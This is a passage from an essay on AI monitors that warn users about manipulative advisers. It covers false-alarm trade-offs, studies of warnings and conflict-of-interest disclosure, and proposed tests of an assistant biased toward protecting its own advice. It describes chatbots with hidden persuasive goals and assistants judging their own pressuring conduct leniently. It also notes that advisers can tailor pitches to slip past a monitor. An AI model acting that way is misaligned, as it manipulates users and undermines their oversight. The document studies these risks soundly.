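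The break-even point also depends on the task. In hiring, the warden prevented fewer bad decisions and spoiled more good ones than usual, so the break-even point there must be above 31%. In the board task, people with a warden chose better even when the adviser was honest, so the warden was worth having however often the adviser was dishonest.

The two kinds of mistake are seldom equally bad. If preventing a bad decision is worth *r* times as much as keeping a good one, the break-even point becomes *c*/(*c* + *ra*):

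| Value of *r* | User study | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 8% | 18% |

Losing her savings would hurt Ruth far more than missing a slightly better fund, so *r* could be large when the bank's adviser is the suspect. But if only 1% of advisers had a hidden goal, *r* would have to exceed 24 on the user-study figures, or 66 on the simulation figures. When her nephew is the suspect, *r* might be less than 1, because a false alarm could make her lose the relative who would look after her. That harm would also last, whereas each decision in the study ended with the task.

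### What the false alarms did

The warden had instructions to stay silent if a request looked routine or its own concerns were speculative. It still gave false alarms, particularly in the hiring and investment tasks.

An honest hiring consultant should mention a candidate's weaknesses, but the warden often treated discussion of trade-offs between the candidates as steering. It told one participant that the adviser was raising doubts about the candidate they had just chosen, "aiming to unseat your decision". That description would fit any good argument against the choice. Ruth's assistant makes the same mistake if it treats her change of mind about the house as evidence against her nephew.

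In the investment task, the participants' stated goal was to maximise their returns, and the honest adviser favoured the fund with the best expected return. Some participants were already inclined to avoid the worst outcome. The warden reinforced that caution and presented the adviser's focus on expected returns as possibly manipulative. It told one person that the adviser had asked a leading question "designed to guide your response". The warden had no goal of its own in this task, but it pushed some people towards a choice that served their stated goal less well.

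Some of the lost decisions did little harm. When an honest coding agent asked for access to a folder, people with a warden usually offered particular files or pasted in the text instead. The study counts this as a failure for the agent, although the person may have lost only a little time.

Participants rated the warden an average of 3.9 out of 5 for trust and 3.8 for reliability and competence. They answered before the researchers explained the study, so they did not know which of the warden's warnings had been false. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of its accuracy, but they suggest that people would take a false alarm seriously.

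A warden might do less damage and still provide much of the protection if it sent only high-risk notes, though the simulation did not test this. Wardens in the simulation sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about advisers with a hidden goal as about honest ones, but they sent more medium-risk notes about the honest advisers.

When manipulation is rarer, a larger share of warnings are false alarms. The monitor in *AI Watchdog* checked conversations in which 10 of the chatbot's 28 messages followed a manipulation script. Its most effective version showed a warning that people could dismiss, and reduced how often they followed the chatbot on steered decisions from 71.7% to 53.7%. On average, this version caught 8.7 of the 10 scripted messages and gave 4.1 warnings about the other 18, so about a third of its warnings were false. If only one message in 28 were manipulative, the same error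 rates would make about seven in eight warnings false.

### Do warnings make people more discerning?

A useful warning should make Ruth resist bad advice without making her resist good advice. Most of the other trials tested only whether a warning helped people resist bad advice.

Warnings reduced a chatbot's influence most in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. For some of them, the interface labelled the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies and explained how they worked. On a 100-point scale, these people's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for people without the labels.

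But the researchers made the chatbot choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. Ruth's assistant would have only the text to go on. When the researchers had a language model look for the tactics in the text alone, it hardly agreed with two human readers. Its kappa scores with them were between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two readers scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other.

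A warning can also use information that the persuader discloses. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot had no label and by 13.1 when a label identified it as AI, which nearly everyone had already realised. When people could also read its instructions, including the order to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that such disclosures can mislead because they depend on what the chatbot's operator chooses to report.

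The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of the claims people resisted after reading the disclosure may have been true. The experiment cannot show whether their resistance was healthy caution or a missed chance to learn something.

The same doubt applies to a simpler approach. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short general warning that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in political attitudes by about 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. People's trust in AI did not fall significantly, which suggests the warning did not put them off AI altogether. But a warning with no information about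 a particular adviser gives people no way to tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one. Orchinik and Rand leave the warning's effect on beneficial persuasion to later work.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows that a warning can weaken the influence of a truthful adviser. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Warned participants also wrote more and argued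 more.

The message worked much like evidential preemption. It made people harder to correct, which would suit an assistant that was wrong about the house.

Findings from misinformation research differ on how far such scepticism spreads. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports both effects for fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, based on three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, is more optimistic. It cites a meta-analysis in which teaching people about manipulation techniques in advance improved their ability to tell true from false, and it suggests that some of the general scepticism may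 result from the design of these studies.

The harm is more predictable when an AI is wrong about a particular claim. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an AI fact-checker lowered people's belief in true headlines that it wrongly labelled false and raised their belief in false headlines that it was unsure about. Current models probably make fewer such errors, but people who trust a better fact-checker may be less likely to notice those that remain.

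### Warnings that did not protect people

Warnings sometimes change what people think of an adviser without changing the adviser's influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less and see it as less objective. The banner did not detectably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to make amends.

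Flattery may be harder to discount than a sales pitch because it concerns the person's view of herself. Ruth could read a banner like that every day above her assistant's messages and still believe the assistant when it tells her she was right to hang up on her nephew. The banner was also general and never changed, unlike the warden's notes, which explained what was wrong with a particular message.

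People often miss an AI's steering even when they are warned about its commercial motive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots promoted sponsored products, and only 35.1% of people detected the bias even with an explicit warning and prominent "Sponsored" labels. But the monitor in *AI Watchdog* changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, so detection isn't the only measure of protection.

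There is less evidence on persuasion by humans. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested protection against a scripted phone scam. Thirty people who received a single AI warning were not significantly more suspicious of the caller than thirty who received none, but groups that small could easily miss a moderate benefit. The researchers suggest that a complex scam calls for warnings that adapt as the call goes on.

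*Beyond Detection* (2026) tests how well language models defend against AI-written scams turn by turn, and its scoring would suit future trials. It records whether the defender steps in before the scammer makes the crucial request. It also scores legitimate conversations separately, counting advice to verify, be wary or stop as a possible false alarm, so a defender that warned about everyone would do badly. None of these trials has an AI warn someone about a relative or friend, which could harm the relationship as well as the decision.

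### A warden with advice to defend

The warden in Wachowiak and colleagues' study had no history with the participants, had not recommended a fund or a candidate, and lost nothing if someone followed the adviser. Ruth's assistant has advised her for two years and has already told her to leave her savings where they are. It could raise false alarms more often than the warden did, and these could be mainly about people who disagree with it. It could also be more accurate, because it knows her finances.

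An experiment could add this history to the investment task. Participants would first spend an hour with an assistant that helps them with small jobs and then recommends a fund. The researchers would arrange for it to recommend the best fund to half of them and the high-fee fund to the rest. Each participant would then talk to a new adviser, who either honestly recommends the best fund or secretly promotes the high-fee one. This produces four cases:

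| The assistant recommended | The new adviser is honest | The new adviser has a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| The best fund | They agree | They disagree |
| The high-fee fund | They disagree | They agree |

The design separates dishonesty from disagreement, which Ruth's assistant may confuse. If a warden defends its own advice, it should raise more false alarms when an honest adviser contradicts the warden's mistake, and miss more manipulation when a dishonest adviser repeats that mistake.

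The assistant would monitor these conversations with its earlier exchange still in context, and so would two fresh copies of the same model. One copy would read the same recommendation attributed to someone else, and the other would see no recommendation. As in the proposed experiment with Ruth's nephew, the copies would help separate the effect of the assistant defending its own advice from the effect of having read it.

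The trial would have to be larger than the original. If people made the right decision after 80% of honest conversations with an unattached warden and 70% with the assistant as warden, detecting that difference reliably would take about 290 honest conversations in each group, more than twice as many as Wachowiak and colleagues probably had. The difference would matter in practice, because if having advice to defend doubled the honest advisers' loss from 8.6 to 17.2 points and changed nothing else, the break-even point in the user study would rise from 20% to 33%.

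Researchers could then replace the new adviser with a person, or tell the warden that the adviser belongs to a competitor. They could also let the adviser prepare for the warden. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser whose client may also consult her own AI, and who tailors the recommendation to that AI's predictable answer. A bank that knew how Ruth's assistant usually responded could write its pitch to avoid a warning. Her nephew probably wouldn't know how to do that, so the assistant might warn her about him more often than about the bank.

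## What would keep an AI from protecting its own influence?

If Ruth's assistant is quicker to warn her about her nephew than about the bank, it may be treating him unfairly, or he may deserve it. We can't determine which from developers' published rules. A more direct check is to show the assistant the same behaviour twice, changing only who does it.

### One standard for everyone

Researchers could build an *attribution swap test* for Ruth's assistant from accounts of people and AIs trying to change someone's mind. In one account, the influencer sends a widow a burglary story every morning for a month while telling her where she ought to live. In another, the influencer sends her one article about heating costs and asks what she thinks. A panel that doesn't know who the influencer was sorts the accounts into pressuring and harmless. The assistant then judges each account in two separate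 conversations. In one it is told that the influencer was a rival, and in the other that the influencer was the assistant itself.

Suppose it gives these results, which are invented:

| | Influencer is a rival | Influencer is the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pressuring conduct flagged | 80% | 55% |
| Harmless conduct flagged | 20% | 5% |

The assistant misses much more of its own pressuring conduct, so it might seem unable to recognise pressure when it is the source. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, leads to a different diagnosis. It assumes that each account leaves the judge with an impression of some strength, and that the judge flags the account if the impression passes a threshold. Pressuring accounts leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′*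 ("d-prime"), and it measures how well the judge tells them apart:

*d′* = *z*(share of pressuring conduct flagged) − *z*(share of harmless conduct flagged)

*z*(*x*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *x* of the area to its left. For rivals, *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. For the assistant's own conduct, it is 0.13 − (−1.64), or about 1.8. The assistant therefore distinguishes pressuring conduct from harmless conduct about equally well in both cases.

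The thresholds are far apart, however. The assistant's threshold for rivals lies exactly halfway between the two averages, while its threshold for itself lies 0.76 standard deviations higher. If half the accounts are pressuring, the assistant flags a rival once it is 50% sure of pressure, but flags itself only once it is about 79% sure.

To correct this, the developer would have to lower the threshold the assistant applies to its own conduct. Teaching it more about manipulation would not help, because it already recognises manipulation well enough. With the threshold at the halfway point, the assistant would flag about 81% of its own pressuring conduct and 19% of its harmless conduct. A simple count of correct answers would barely show the problem, since the assistant is right 80% of the time about rivals and 75% about itself.

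A developer might reply that the assistant pressures people less often than its rivals do, so a careful judge should want stronger evidence before concluding that it has. That could be true, but it would justify the whole gap only if pressure made up half of the rivals' conduct in such cases and only about a fifth of the assistant's. The developer would need evidence of this other than the assistant's favorable view of its own conduct.

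People can be lenient in the same way. In *What's It To Me?*, over 200 participants judged the ethics of researchers' financial conflicts of interest. Those who believed they had a small personal interest in letting the research go ahead judged the conflicts more leniently.

Changing the names may not be enough to reveal the bias, because an assistant might recognise its own phrasing under someone else's name, as participants in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) could tell expert advice from AI advice without any label. Researchers can have someone rewrite every account in the same plain style, though this also removes any pressure that came from the wording. Changing the names also does not capture the larger effect that Khullar and colleagues found when a model had actually done the work it was judging.

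The test therefore needs the assistant's real conversations. With Ruth's consent, researchers could take episodes from her two years of transcripts and ask the assistant about them with that history still in context. They would ask a fresh copy of the model about the same episodes, giving it the same background about Ruth but presenting the nephew as the influencer. They could also do the reverse and insert one of his letters into the transcript as if the assistant had written it. Some episodes should cover a whole month, because no single morning's choice of news stories would look like pressure.

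Another approach is to vary the size of the stake. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) sets out such a test for advice in general. A model is given a number, *ω*, and sends a message to someone who must choose a number close to it, but the model does best if that person chooses *ω* + *b*. The design raises *b* from zero in steps to see whether the messages become less informative, using four models and 12,000 messages. In a version for Ruth's assistant, a nephew could offer to take over none, some or all of the paperwork she now does with it. A fresh copy's suspicion would reflect the added risk to her money. If the assistant's suspicion rose faster than the copy's, the stake would be a likely cause.

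If the real differences were as large as the invented ones, about 55 pressuring accounts and 75 harmless ones under each name would usually be enough to detect them. An outside auditor should choose the accounts, since a developer that wrote its own test could make it easy to pass. Even then, an assistant that recognised the test might be more careful during it than it is with Ruth.

### A separate judge

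A swap test measures how an assistant behaves on average, but Ruth wants to know about one person, her nephew. If the assistant has a stake in the answer, someone else could answer her question instead.

There is good evidence for using an unbiased adviser when one is available. Robertson (2011, *Emory Law Journal*) concluded that having one was the strongest determinant of how well laypeople did. But laypeople also seemed to be poor judges of whether they needed one, so he doubted that the market would supply enough unbiased advice and suggested mandatory or subsidised second opinions. The assistant should therefore not wait for Ruth to think of asking someone else, and could offer her an outside opinion whenever it is about to criticise a person who disputes its advice.

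The timing and labelling of that opinion matter. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that people gave less weight to advice from someone with a conflict of interest when they also had advice from someone without one. This happened only when both advisers' positions were disclosed, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived together. Ruth's assistant will seldom give her clearly biased advice, since its case against the move may be reasonable. The two opinions also won't arrive together if she hears that case for two years before seeing a solicitor for an hour.

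She may also find the solicitor less impressive than the AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots had shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the groups, so a better rating need not mean more influence, at least over one decision about charity.

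A model from another developer would be quicker and cheaper than a solicitor, but it would add less if it made the same mistakes as the assistant. Suppose the assistant misses 45% of its own pressuring conduct, as in the swap test, and the second model misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. If the assistant also misses everything the second model misses, both will miss 20%. Their mistakes could well overlap, because models from different developers tend to favour AI-written text, and both will rate the nephew's letter as clumsy.

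The second developer also has a commercial stake. It might gain a customer if Ruth lost faith in her assistant, and that incentive would make its model too harsh. Or, if two developers' models regularly judged each other, both developers might find it convenient to be lenient. Robertson suggests blinding experts and paying them for performance, and both ideas would suit an AI judge. To blind the judge, someone could remove the companies' names and put both sides' arguments into the same plain form. The judge's developer could earn a fee based on the judge's accuracy in test cases with known answers, mixed in among the real ones. Neither the assistant nor its developer should choose the judge, given how often the coding agents in *The Quiet Bundling* appointed their own model.

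These precautions do little good if the assistant writes the account that the judge reads. The assistant could leave out its own stories about fraud without meaning to deceive anyone. The judge should see as much of the original conversations as Ruth agrees to share, and should hear from the nephew.

### Letting the rivals answer

Economists have studied when a person can rely on advisers who each want a different decision. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider advisers whose information the decision-maker can verify. Suppose the nephew has a survey of the flat, which he would show Ruth if it reported no damp. If Ruth is shrewd and knows he has the survey, she can infer from his silence that the flat is damp, and she doesn't need a second adviser. If she is less shrewd or doesn't know about the survey, she could miss this. Competition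 then helps if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because there is always an adviser who wants her to know the fact that another would like to hide.

Much of what Ruth hears is impossible to verify, such as whether her nephew wants her company. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, analyse a decision-maker who consults two biased experts one after the other. The decision-maker never gains by consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposite biases, a chance for rebuttal may also bring out everything the experts know. A second AI that also benefits when Ruth stays at home and uses AI would therefore be a poor check on the first. Her nephew is a better check because he wants something else.

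Opposed interests don't always bring out the truth, though. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug works for a fifth of consumers, and a company can run a test that tells each consumer whether its own drug will work for her. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Per 100 consumers, the first and second company sell:

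| | Second company doesn't test | Second company tests |
|---|---|---|
| First company doesn't test | 25 and 25 | 40 and 20 |
| First company tests | 20 and 40 | 34 and 34 |

If both companies tested, both would sell more than if neither did. But each sells more by not testing, whatever the other does. It sells 25 rather than 20 if the other doesn't test, and 40 rather than 34 if the other does. So neither tests, and consumers learn nothing. If each company could test its competitor's drug as well, each would want to, and consumers could learn everything.

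Gentzkow and Kamenica derive a general condition from this. Whatever the parties want, colluding never reveals more than competing if each party alone can add the information needed to bring the total up to any fuller account that all of them could give together. If some party can't, competition reveals less than collusion for some preferences.

Ruth's household doesn't meet this condition. The nephew hasn't seen the transcripts, so he can't point out what the assistant has been telling her, and the assistant can't inspect the flat. A right of reply would do little for him unless he knew what the assistant had claimed. With Ruth's permission, the assistant could send him its specific claims and the relevant parts of its record. She might have good reason to refuse, because a nephew who really was exploiting her could punish her for talking about him.

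Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no party can drown out the others with useless messages, because the listener can take in everything without effort. An assistant that writes to Ruth every day can easily drown out a nephew who visits on Sundays. If it also sorts her post, it can keep his answer from her. She should therefore receive his reply in his own words, without a summary by the assistant, next to a statement of about the same length from the assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that limiting the assistant's length in this way could remove much of an AI's advantage.

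The effort of answering is another problem. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing verifiable information takes effort, one party may disclose less because it expects another to disclose more, so adding a party can leave the listener worse off. If Ruth's friend also has doubts about the assistant, she and the nephew may each leave the argument to the other.

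### Disclosing the stake

It would be simpler for the assistant to tell Ruth that it has advised her against moving and that its developer earns more if she keeps using it. She is entitled to know this, though it is much less clear whether knowing it would help her.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. Students earned money for accurately guessing the value of the coins in six jars, which were worth $18.16 on average. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and had written advice from another student who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. In half of the latter cases, a note in large type under the advice disclosed this incentive. Cain gives the full results in his doctoral dissertation.

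| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. When the guessers knew about the conflict, they moved further from the advice by about $2.50 on average, but the advice had risen by $4. Their average guess was almost exactly right only because guesses that were much too high balanced others that were much too low.

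Cain and colleagues propose two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also feel less obliged to be fair to someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

The coin jars had a flaw, as Cain acknowledges. Even unconflicted advisers tended to guess too low, so exaggeration sometimes brought the advice closer to the truth. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) therefore used house sale prices, which participants had much more information about. The results were similar. Sunita Sah repeated that experiment in 2019 and also found that disclosure made advisers more biased. She found that disclosure had little or no effect on how recipients used the advice, but when the two experiments were combined, recipients were financially worse off with disclosure.

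Not every experiment has found that disclosure does harm. In *Disclosing advisor’s interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers did not think deception more acceptable after disclosure and did not expect it to change the listener's reaction much. The evidence for moral licensing in general is also weaker than it once looked. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three failures to reproduce an earlier finding that people give less to charity after writing about their good qualities. These failures do not refute the results with coins and houses, which could come from advisers compensating for expected distrust.

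A disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice with different prizes, and one die was clearly the better choice. Some advisers would win something only if the person picked the worse die. When these advisers recommended it without disclosing their interest, 52% of people complied. When the advisers disclosed it, 81% complied, although they trusted the advice less. They felt that refusing would be like calling the adviser corrupt. People felt less pressure when an outside source told them about the conflict privately, they had time to think, or they could choose out of the adviser's sight.

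None of these experiments used an AI adviser, so they don't show whether Ruth would mind offending a program, though after two years she might mind a good deal. Still, someone other than the assistant could easily tell her about its stake, perhaps in a yearly letter from an auditor that she could read without the assistant.

Disclosure seems to help in some experiments, such as those where advisers have reputations to protect, listeners can punish them, or professional norms put the client first. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious that an adviser was lying. In one, the adviser knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it was plainly false, and feedback later exposed this. Real advisers with a conflict of interest often believe what they say. They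 work in areas where the best course is uncertain, so the option that pays them can look like the best one. Ruth's assistant is in that position, since it may sincerely think the nephew is manipulating her.

Loewenstein and colleagues note that people often can't use a disclosure because they don't know how the conflict affects the advice. But with an assistant, unlike a doctor, an auditor can measure that effect by running a swap test. The letter to Ruth could then report, for example, that the assistant flagged 80% of pressuring conduct by others but only 55% of its own. The same test could show whether the assistant becomes more lenient towards itself after disclosing its stake, which would parallel what happened with the coins.

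Aguirre and colleagues want developers to first remove clear conflicts through design, then disclose any that remain where users will notice them. They expect that if developers only had to declare conflicts, the declarations would be buried in terms of use or become so common that everyone dismisses them, like privacy notices on websites. That order fits the experiments, in which people with unconflicted advisers generally did best.

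### Limits on what the assistant may do

Developers can also restrict what an assistant does with a suspicion, so that a biased suspicion does less damage. For example, they can have it describe conduct instead of judging character. It could tell Ruth that her nephew rang after ten on four nights last week and mentioned burglaries each time, without calling him manipulative. Ruth can check the times against her phone, and the nephew can dispute the description or explain that he works late.

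*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists falsifiability among the properties that a trustworthy AI of this kind must have, and a list of calls is much more falsifiable than a verdict on a man's motives. Some evidence also supports pointing to sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI, describes one large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Citing sources was associated with less reliance on incorrect ones.

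Ruth will still draw conclusions about the nephew's character. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, labeling a chatbot's tactics reduced how much people intended to rely on its advice by about half a standard deviation, and lowered their opinion of its ethics and intentions by about 0.85 standard deviations. A true description can also be one-sided, so the assistant should include the calls in which the nephew didn't mention burglaries. It should also describe its own conduct in the same terms, for instance by telling Ruth how many stories about property fraud it put in her summaries that week.

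The assistant should also warn rather than block, since Ruth can ignore a mistaken warning. If something does need to be paused, the restriction should expire unless an outsider extends it, as a guardian's restriction on visitors does under the American model law.

Time alone may not improve her judgment. People who had a cooling-off period in the dice experiments were less likely to follow bad advice. But in a study of 400 people that the review also describes, slowing them down could reduce their reliance on AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A delay is most useful if someone with no stake in the matter looks at it before the delay ends.

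The assistant would be fairer still if it acted on rules Ruth chose before any quarrel began. She could decide in January that it should query any payment over £2,000 to someone new, say nothing about religion unless she asks, and never hide her post. When the nephew makes his offer in June, the assistant would then find it harder to invent a rule that counts against him.

But people change their minds, and a rule can remain after the reasons for it are gone. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. A personal AI adviser can "drop anchor" and preserve the values its user began with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever she values now. Dropping anchor could trap Ruth in her old opinions, while chasing the horizon would let anyone who changed her values change her protection too. Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user about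 the change. It should be open to her new values but not accept a radical change without a comparably strong reason, and it should point out where her behaviour doesn't match her stated values.

Checking whether Ruth really means a change is sensible if the adviser is neutral. But if she wants to drop a rule that limits the assistant, or give her nephew more say, that conversation gives the assistant another chance to influence her. She should be able to make these changes at once, without discussing them. A rule that protects her money could take a day to lapse, so that a swindler on the phone can't talk her out of it during the call.

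### When stepping aside would leave her to a swindler

Under these limits, a thief could empty Ruth's account while the assistant politely describes conduct and refers her to a solicitor. People who live alone, as she does, may have nobody else to notice. An assistant that always stayed out of matters in which it had a stake would be useless in some of the cases where she needed it most.

How far the AI should go depends less on the total amount at risk than on how much she would permanently lose before somebody else could look at the case. The threshold for a warning, *F*/(*F* + *M*), also works for a temporary hold if *M* is that loss and *F* is the harm of delaying an honest rival.

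Suppose a caller who says he is from her bank's fraud department wants £20,000 within the hour, and delaying an honest payment by a day would do £100 worth of harm. Holding the payment is then worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above about 0.5%. The house is worth far more, but a sale takes months. If blocking the nephew's calls for a week would save her about £100 in wasted fees, and a wrongful block would do harm she would put at £1,000, the assistant would have to be about 91% sure that the block was justified, which is more confidence than it should have about someone who disagrees with it.

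The low threshold for the caller would allow holds on a great many innocent payments, and the assistant's own estimate of the probability may be biased. A hold should therefore also require Ruth's prior authority and a sign of danger that an outsider can check, such as a familiar fraud script. The resulting rule has three grades:

| If the assistant did nothing for now | What it may do |
|---|---|
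| Any loss would be small or easy to undo | Answer her questions and correct false statements |
| A serious loss could follow, but someone else has time to look first | Warn her unprompted, state its own stake and suggest an outside judge |
| A serious and permanent loss could follow within hours, and an outsider can check the sign of danger | Use a short hold she has authorised, tell her at once and contact her bank or a person she has named |

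If Ruth never authorised a hold, the assistant can only warn her as clearly as possible and give her the bank's number. Some people in that position will lose their money. Developers could make this less common by asking every new user about holds before there is a rival the assistant could be biased against.

The nephew falls in the middle grade. Selling the house would be serious and hard to reverse, but there is time for a solicitor to see Ruth alone and for someone independent to value the property. The assistant can tell her that his burglary figures are wrong and that a friend of his hopes to buy the house. It should add that it has advised against the move for two years and that she would probably use the assistant less if he did her paperwork. He should have the chance to answer the point about his friend, and his calls and letters should reach her as usual. If she had a hospital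 appointment the next morning and he threatened to stop driving her there, the matter would be more urgent. The assistant should then help her book other transport, which doesn't require judging him.

A tenth of Ruth's pension belongs in the lowest grade if she gives it monthly and can stop at any time. The assistant can work out what she would have left to live on, but it has no special knowledge of what she owes her church, and she has told it not to discuss religion unless she asks. If the group wanted her savings by Friday, the size and haste of the gift would justify a warning, regardless of the assistant's opinion of the building fund.

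The bank's AI adviser could move Ruth's savings into the fund in minutes, but she could probably sell it again and lose mainly the charges and any fall in its price. A warning before she agrees is therefore usually the right response, unless leaving the fund carries a heavy penalty. Competition should work better here than it does with the nephew. Both AIs can read the fund's published charges and past returns, so either can reveal what the other leaves out, and neither can easily out-argue the other. But both gain if Ruth keeps taking her financial questions to an AI, so they may share a bias towards that. The assistant should therefore have a standing instruction to tell her how to find a human adviser who earns nothing from the fund.
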